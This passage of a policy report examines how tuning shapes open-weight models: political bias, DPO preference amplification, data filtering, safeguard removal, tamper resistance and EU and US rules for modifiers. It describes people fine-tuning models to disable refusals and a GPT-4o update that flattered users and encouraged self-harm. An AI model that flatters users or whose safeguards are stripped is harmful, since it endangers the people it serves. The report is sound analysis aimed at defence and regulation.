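The most serious gap is that all the training and test prompts were in English, and Nous has published no results in Chinese. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that suggests why this matters. Text scripted by China's Publicity Department appears often in common multilingual training data, and widely used commercial models can reproduce its phrases. GPT-3.5, an American model, described China much more favourably when the researchers asked in Chinese. They then compared 37 countries that are each home to most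 speakers of a particular language. The more a state controlled its media, the more favourably models described its government in that language.

GPT-3.5 is old, and the researchers say it is unclear how later models will respond to such text. But OpenAI had no reason to train GPT-3.5 to praise China, so this bias probably came from pre-training and survived all of OpenAI's later training. If Qwen has the same kind of bias in addition to the effects of Alibaba's tuning, Nous may have removed only the part that shows in English. Asking Arete the same 803 questions in Chinese would be an easy way to check.

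A developer's own choices also matter, since Chinese models trained on similar text differ from one another. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested models for the evaluation company Vals AI with hundreds of questions in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

### How a mixture of opinions becomes a preference

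Nous trained on answers that nearly all pointed in one direction. Real preference data are usually mixed because the people who supply them disagree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from mixed data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. Of these, 200 divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 divided people by education and 104 by religion. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets in which the first group's share of the answers, *p*, rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 2 7B on these sets, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

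The study measures the result with an agreement score. If *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer and *n*₂ the number on which it gives the second group's, the score is

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the tuned model's answers match the Democrats' on 90 questions and the Republicans' on 10. Its agreement score is 0.9, so it has amplified the imbalance in the data by 0.2.

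Every model and every sequence of methods amplified the imbalance on rephrased training questions. Supervised fine-tuning and sequences ending in DPO amplified it most, and sequences ending in GRPO least. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less far. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the amplification but did not prevent the model from learning the preference.

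A developer who collects comparisons from a town where 60% of people hold one view may therefore get a model that expresses that view much more than 60% of the time. This is a problem for any attempt to share control by gathering many people's preferences, because the minority's views can almost disappear from the answers even though the minority took part.

### Undoing an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training can remove a preference. They made eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again. Supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to neutral when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to neutralise a strong preference. Some sequences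 that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any mixture of answers.

The formula behind DPO suggests a reason. If a share *q* of the comparisons favours answer *a* over answer *b*, the best model under the DPO loss satisfies

log [π(*a*) / π(*b*)] = log [π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)] + (1/β) log [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

When *q* = 0.5, the last term is zero, so the tuned model keeps the preference of the starting model, π₀. The formula also predicts that tuning can amplify a majority in the comparisons. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority for *a* multiplies the odds of *a* by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. To cancel a starting preference of 99 to 1, the developer would need about 61% of the comparisons to oppose it. GRPO has a different weakness because it has nothing to compare when a model chooses the same option every time.

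A developer who starts from someone else's biased assistant will not make it neutral by training it with DPO on balanced comparisons. Nous may have been wise to use supervised fine-tuning alone, although Liu and colleagues found that this method also strongly amplifies imbalances.

Two models with the same final preference can differ in how easily that preference can be changed. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama that had leaned Republican since their first stage of training with versions that had started out neutral and became Republican later. An intervention that leaves the weights unchanged flipped 2% of the answers in the first group and 10% in the second. One that alters the weights flipped 20% and 36%, respectively. Versions whose original preference had been reversed were also easier to flip.

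Arete resembles the reversed versions, because Nous trained it against a tendency it already had. Its new answers may therefore be less stable than those of a model that never had the tendency. This is only a guess until someone tests it, because the experiment used smaller models and multiple-choice questions about American politics.

The study also found that preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student, even when the student's training data contain no questions about opinions. One company's experiment seems to conflict with that finding. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, whereas the student's was that there was evidence the state had held them in "internment-type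 facilities".

The two results are compatible. CTGT claims only that students do not always follow the teacher's censorship, and a student that learned about the camps in its own pre-training could easily keep that knowledge. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers stop worrying about inherited bias. The safe course for a developer is to test the student on subjects where the teacher is known to be unreliable, whatever the training data covered.

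### What changes inside the model

*Represented but misread* comes closest to observing directly what tuning does. In that study, post-training made models worse at answering whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but better at answering whether a negated statement was true.

In the two models whose developers had published the weights after every stage, the judgement of authorship got worse during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. To locate the change, the study joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and checked which half carried it. The change was in the early layers for authorship and in the middle layers for negation. It should have been in the last layers if tuning were only a thin coating on top of the base model.

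From the middle of the network onwards, the change came from the positions after the text, where the model processes the question, rather than from the tuned model's representation of the text itself. The study therefore concludes that its results for the representation of the text largely fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but that the change is not limited to the final steps and can make a judgement much better or much worse.

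Small amounts of data could make the model's judgement better or worse. In the study, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data made the model better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But it began to rank chat messages the wrong way round, because it had learned a rule from the news texts that didn't hold for chat. A developer who fixes a fault with a few thousand examples should therefore test the model on other kinds of material too.

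Tuning also changed how models used information about how common something is. When told what share of a set of texts was AI-written, base models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the tuned models adjusted them too much. Probably nobody trained the models to do this. A hospital that tunes a model to be polite to patients could change how the model weighs the odds of a diagnosis without noticing, because a test of politeness would not show the change.

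### Acting before the weights exist

If later training mostly draws on what a model already knows, the most dependable way to keep it from helping with something dangerous is to make sure it never learns how. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review attempts to do this by removing dangerous material from the pre-training text. They argue that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

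One of the main experiments is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered pre-training data to build safeguards into open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, who include an author of that work, report that the filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons. The multi-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

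For Olmo 3 32B, 1% of the pre-training bill would be about $21,000, which is cheap for the organisation doing the pre-training. Anyone who disagrees with the filter after the release would have to pay for enough trials to know that a new one works, then repeat the whole stage for about $2.1 million. A downstream developer can only choose between base models that others have filtered, and with most open-weight models it cannot inspect the data to see what they removed.

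Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when developers use it to remove a whole scientific or technical field. It does much less for narrow scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as toxic language or the willingness to refuse. In one test with OpenAI's gpt-oss, it had no useful effect, possibly because of how the developers carried it out. Developers seldom state in their model descriptions how much text they filtered out, so outsiders can't easily compare a success with a failure.

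Some dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that has read nothing about software attacks will be little help to people defending against them. Models can also piece together general knowledge from scattered hints, so documents that each look harmless may together teach them something dangerous. And a developer may discover an error in the filter only at the end of a long training run.

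These limits suggest that the original developer has the best chance of keeping knowledge of chosen dangerous fields out of a model. Conversational manner, political framing and the rules for refusing ordinary requests depend more on later training, which many more people can do. But pre-training text also affects political attitudes, as the study in *Nature* indicates, so a government that fills the web with its own account can influence models without tuning any of them.

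### How safeguards get lost

Downstream developers can add safeguards to an open model, but others with the same access can remove them. Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They report that people have tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their refusals. Altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

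Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it to. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to bring out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. Preference tuning with DPO also lowered safety scores, slightly for Olmo 3.1 Instruct and a great deal for an Olmo model tuned by Karouzos and colleagues.

The findings about shallow alignment may explain this. If a model's refusals depend on a few components or on the opening words of its replies, training for another purpose can disturb them without affecting the rest of its behaviour. If the new examples cover only recipes or invoices, for instance, the loss rewards helpful answers to those requests but doesn't penalize the model for losing the ability to refuse others. Skill tests would then look normal, as Arete's did, and only new safety tests would reveal the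 change.

Safeguards outside the model are even easier to remove. A developer can distribute a filter for harmful requests along with open weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter off.

Mistakes also last longer in open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

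### Making removal expensive

Researchers working on tamper resistance accept that a determined person can eventually remove any safeguard, and try to make removal slow and expensive. A safeguard that takes a large budget and a skilled team to defeat will stop most people, even if it doesn't stop a government. In the terms of the study of task complexity, a very short program may be enough to bring back a dangerous ability after ordinary safety training, because the ability is still there. A defender wants that program to be as long and as hard to find as possible.

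Filtering pre-training data leaves dangerous knowledge out of the model, so an attacker has to teach it the subject rather than just unlock it. That requires the dangerous material, the expertise to choose it, and access to chips. Other researchers work on training methods that make a finished model harder to alter in harmful ways, or that try to remove knowledge after pre-training. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as additional defences and list their reliability among the field's unsolved problems.

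They also want developers to attack their own models before release, by tuning them as an adversary would and measuring which behaviors return. Testing only the published model underestimates the risk, since its refusals are weak evidence of how it will behave after a day of further training. A developer can also offer limited access through its own service first, learn how people misuse the model, and publish the weights later. Z.ai seems to be doing something similar with GLM-5.4.

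Tamper resistance could conflict with the purpose of open base models, which people download in order to change. A method that made weights resist all further training would stop the Cantonese team and the museum as well as the attacker. Filtering the training data is more selective because it affects only the subject removed, but a university that studies vaccines may need that subject. The university could then look for a base model without that filter, but so could anyone else, including an attacker.

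A tuned model's alignment has less to withstand when an organisation runs the model on its own computers and offers it only through its own website or app, because its patients, pupils or customers cannot retrain it. The organisation can also put filters around the model and keep the old version in case a new one misbehaves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The main threat to alignment is then the organisation's own next round of tuning, or a move to a newer base model, which does not automatically inherit any of the earlier training.

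## What does the law ask of those who modify a model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can strengthen or weaken its safeguards, so a law that covers only the company that pre-trained the model may miss whoever changed it last. The European Union mainly uses computing power to decide whether a modifier takes on the duties of a model's provider. The 
modifier does so if its training uses more than a third as much computation as the original model's training did. The American states with laws on advanced AI use a fixed and much higher threshold. Hardly any of the tuning described so far comes near either threshold, although a developer can still acquire duties through what it uses the model for.

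### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name or trademark. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but the model can be free of charge and the provider can be based anywhere.

The Act does not specify when someone who changes another organisation's model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. The modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause). The usual sign of such a change is that

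computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model.

For ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, the comparison depends on the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* computation, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, and *N* is the same for the modifier and the original developer. The modifier therefore passes the one-third threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. For Olmo 3 32B, that means more than 1.8 trillion tokens, whereas the Cantonese team's whole collection of text contained 784 million.

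If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the relative one. Olmo 3 32B took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its modifiers may use up to 3.5 × 10²³. If the Allen Institute had kept its figures secret, modifiers might have been limited to 3.3 × 10²², about a tenth as much. The fixed threshold also treats models of different sizes unequally, which the Commission wanted to avoid. It allows about 690 billion tokens of further training on a model with 8 billion parameters, but only about 79 billion on one with 70 billion.

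The definition of training compute also matters, and it depends on whether the model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. It is unclear whether this includes generating the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which takes up most of that stage. For a model with systemic risk, the count is broader and includes generating private synthetic data, even examples the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of teacher models.

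An earlier draft was far stricter. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for everyone who modifies a model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning would very probably have exceeded it, since it took 18,070 GPU-hours, which even at a tenth of the chips' top speed amounts to twice that many operations.

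### What a modifier must do above the line

A modifier that becomes a provider has to

- document the modification, including new sources of training data, for regulators
- give similar information to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

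These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. For example, a developer that trains someone else's model further on Finnish text does not have to document the English text used in the original training.

Open release removes some of the duties. If the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and the licence is free and open, the provider doesn't need to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

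The Commission interprets "free and open" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, though it may contain proportionate safety restrictions. A developer that tuned Kimi K3 probably couldn't claim the exemption, because it cannot give others more freedom than Moonshot's licence gave it. A developer also can't claim the exemption if it offers the model only through a paid website, but it can sell optional support.

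The exemption frees the original developer of an open model from preparing technical documentation, which includes the computing resources used. As a result, a modifier may be less able to work out when its own legal obligations begin.

### Two worked cases

If a French company downloaded the base version of Olmo 3 32B and repeated the post-training for Instruct, including the fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it would use 2.3% as many GPU-hours as training the base took. GPU-hours are not an exact measure of operations, but the company would have to do about fourteen times as much training to reach a third of the base's total. Even the Think version, whose post-training takes many more GPU-hours, reaches only about 10%.

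Compute spent on failed trials would not change the answer, because a failed trial does not update the weights of the model that the company releases. This holds even when the trials are large, as with the Olmo team's post-training experiments on both model sizes, which took more GPU-hours than training the 32-billion-parameter base. The Allen Institute would be in a different position from the French company, because the Commission treats a provider's own post-training as further development of the same model.

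Suppose that a base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and a modifier uses another 9 × 10²⁴ to train it further. That is nine times the threshold of 10²⁴. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the computation behind those weights to the total. The total here is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, although the base model fell below that level. The modifier would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

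This second case is an illustration, not a finding about Cursor or any other company. Cursor has not published the figures needed for a legal assessment of Composer 2.

### Uncertainty below the line

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that it expects most fine-tuning not to bring these duties. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also call the one-third figure indicative, so it may not settle every case. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the underlying test, whether a change is significant, as one that regulators apply case by case.

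Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for a modified model's compliance. But it sees a possible exception when the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark, based on a principle in the Commission's handbook on product law. Nearly every tuned model gets a new name, as when Nous Research called its version of Qwen "Arete". If a new name were enough, many modifiers would become providers after a few hours of training, which is hard to reconcile with what the Commission expects. Orrick's reading still gives a cautious company a reason to keep records of its data and tests.

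A developer that pays another company to do the training may still have the legal duties itself. The Commission regards a company as the provider if it has a general-purpose model developed for it and then puts that model on the market. When a customer tunes a model through an online service, control of the weights may help decide whether the customer or the service's operator modified it.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

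In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received one because they had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before then as very cooperative.

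### Duties that depend on use

A developer far below the one-third line can still have heavy duties under other parts of the Act, because these concern the finished system and its purpose. A company that spends an afternoon tuning a small model to rank job applicants has built what the Act calls a high-risk system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance treats such a tool as high-risk when its scores are the main basis for decisions. Under the same guidance, if a company advertises an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as intended.

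Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. Mayer Brown lists no change to the one-third rule among the amendments. From 2 December 2026, they also ban systems made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them from creating such material. Someone who removes the safeguards from an image generator and sells it can therefore break the law even if the change took little computation.

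### How three American states count fine-tuning

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 target catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. All three cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by stopping pre-training just below the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

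The wording is less clear about someone who tunes another company's frontier model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's version, which counts the original run plus modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a start-up could add an hour of tuning to a model that took 10²⁶ operations and become the developer of a frontier model. California's statute suggests a narrower reading, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use, so a modifier would have to exceed the threshold with its own training. No court has had to choose between these readings, and few open models are large enough to raise the problem. Olmo 3 32B, for example, used about 1% of the threshold.

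The first version of New York's frontier AI law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It could have applied to a fairly small model if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's answers. The legislature removed that provision in 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

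All three states set the same revenue threshold. The most demanding duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model is still a frontier developer and has some duties. The revenue threshold makes no difference to most downstream developers because they never reach the computing threshold.

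California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's law applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, large developers must publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says these begin on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the Illinois definitions materially identical to those in the other two states, so a modifier outside one law will almost certainly be outside all three.

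SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate compute threshold for modifiers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The table converts the different thresholds into chip rental costs, again assuming an H100 runs at 30% of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour.

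| Rule | Computation that brings a modifier in | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 2025 (not adopted) | 3 × 10²¹ | $6,000 |
| EU, original computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | $62,000 |
| EU, starting from Olmo 3 32B | 3.5 × 10²³ | $660,000 |
| EU, systemic risk, original computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.2 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | $56 million |
| California, New York and Illinois, if only the modifier's own training counts | 10²⁶ | $190 million |

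### Is computing power the right measure?

Computing power has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A regulator can check it against records of chip use. By contrast, most downstream developers don't have the specialists needed to test whether a modification has made a model more dangerous. Nobody could run such tests on every model derived from Qwen, of which there are more than 150,000.

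A modification can fall far below a compute threshold and still change a model in important ways. By the usual estimate, Nous needed about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to change Qwen's answers on Chinese politics, roughly one four-thousandth of the lowest threshold in the EU's final guidelines. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, sometimes by accident. Conversely, a group that continued pre-training on a vast amount of Finnish text could cross the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

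A relative threshold also does not account for modifications that build on one another. If three groups tuned a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original computation, they would nearly double the total, but none would cross the threshold alone.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities and that few current modifications meet the one-third criterion, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It can still apply the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk, which could in principle cover a dangerous modification made with little compute. A small developer would then have little warning that it had become a provider. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature likewise accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks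 and require further legislation.

### Dividing the responsibility

One way to close the gap would be to give every modifier some duties. But even modest paperwork could deter a volunteer group or a university team, and it would do little to stop someone who publishes a deliberately unsafe model under a false name. Supporters could reply that the duties can be light. A developer might only have to state which model it started from, what kind of data it used and whether it repeated the original safety tests. Many model pages on Hugging Face provide less than that.

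Putting every duty on the original developer spares small groups the burden, but that developer cannot control the copies. The Commission accepts that the original provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. In Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification. That safeguard no longer helps once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone may then modify them.

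In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modification, for example by restricting which modifications are possible. They think direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But they worry that such rules would be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation, because downstream developers are numerous and varied. Their alternatives to direct rules include voluntary guidance and clearer rules on when a modifier is liable for harm.

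The main objection to their preferred approach is that it is hard to apply to open models. A company that offers tuning through its own service can inspect the training data and refuse a job, but it has no such control over weights that others have downloaded. The duty would have to apply before the weights are released, and a company that could not meet it might have to withhold the model from everyone. Liability has a different weakness, which is that an injured person has to find the modifier and prove that the modification caused the harm, and an anonymous modifier may have no money to pay.

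The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, took a more permissive position in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the release of weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess how much risk open weights add beyond what people could already do by other means, and be ready to act if that risk grew. Waiting for evidence protects small developers from rules based on speculation.

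Critics can reply that waiting to impose restrictions works badly for model weights, because nobody could recall weights released in 2026 to comply with a restriction imposed in 2027. The agency's approach therefore depends on tests that detect dangerous abilities before release, including abilities that appear only after further tuning.
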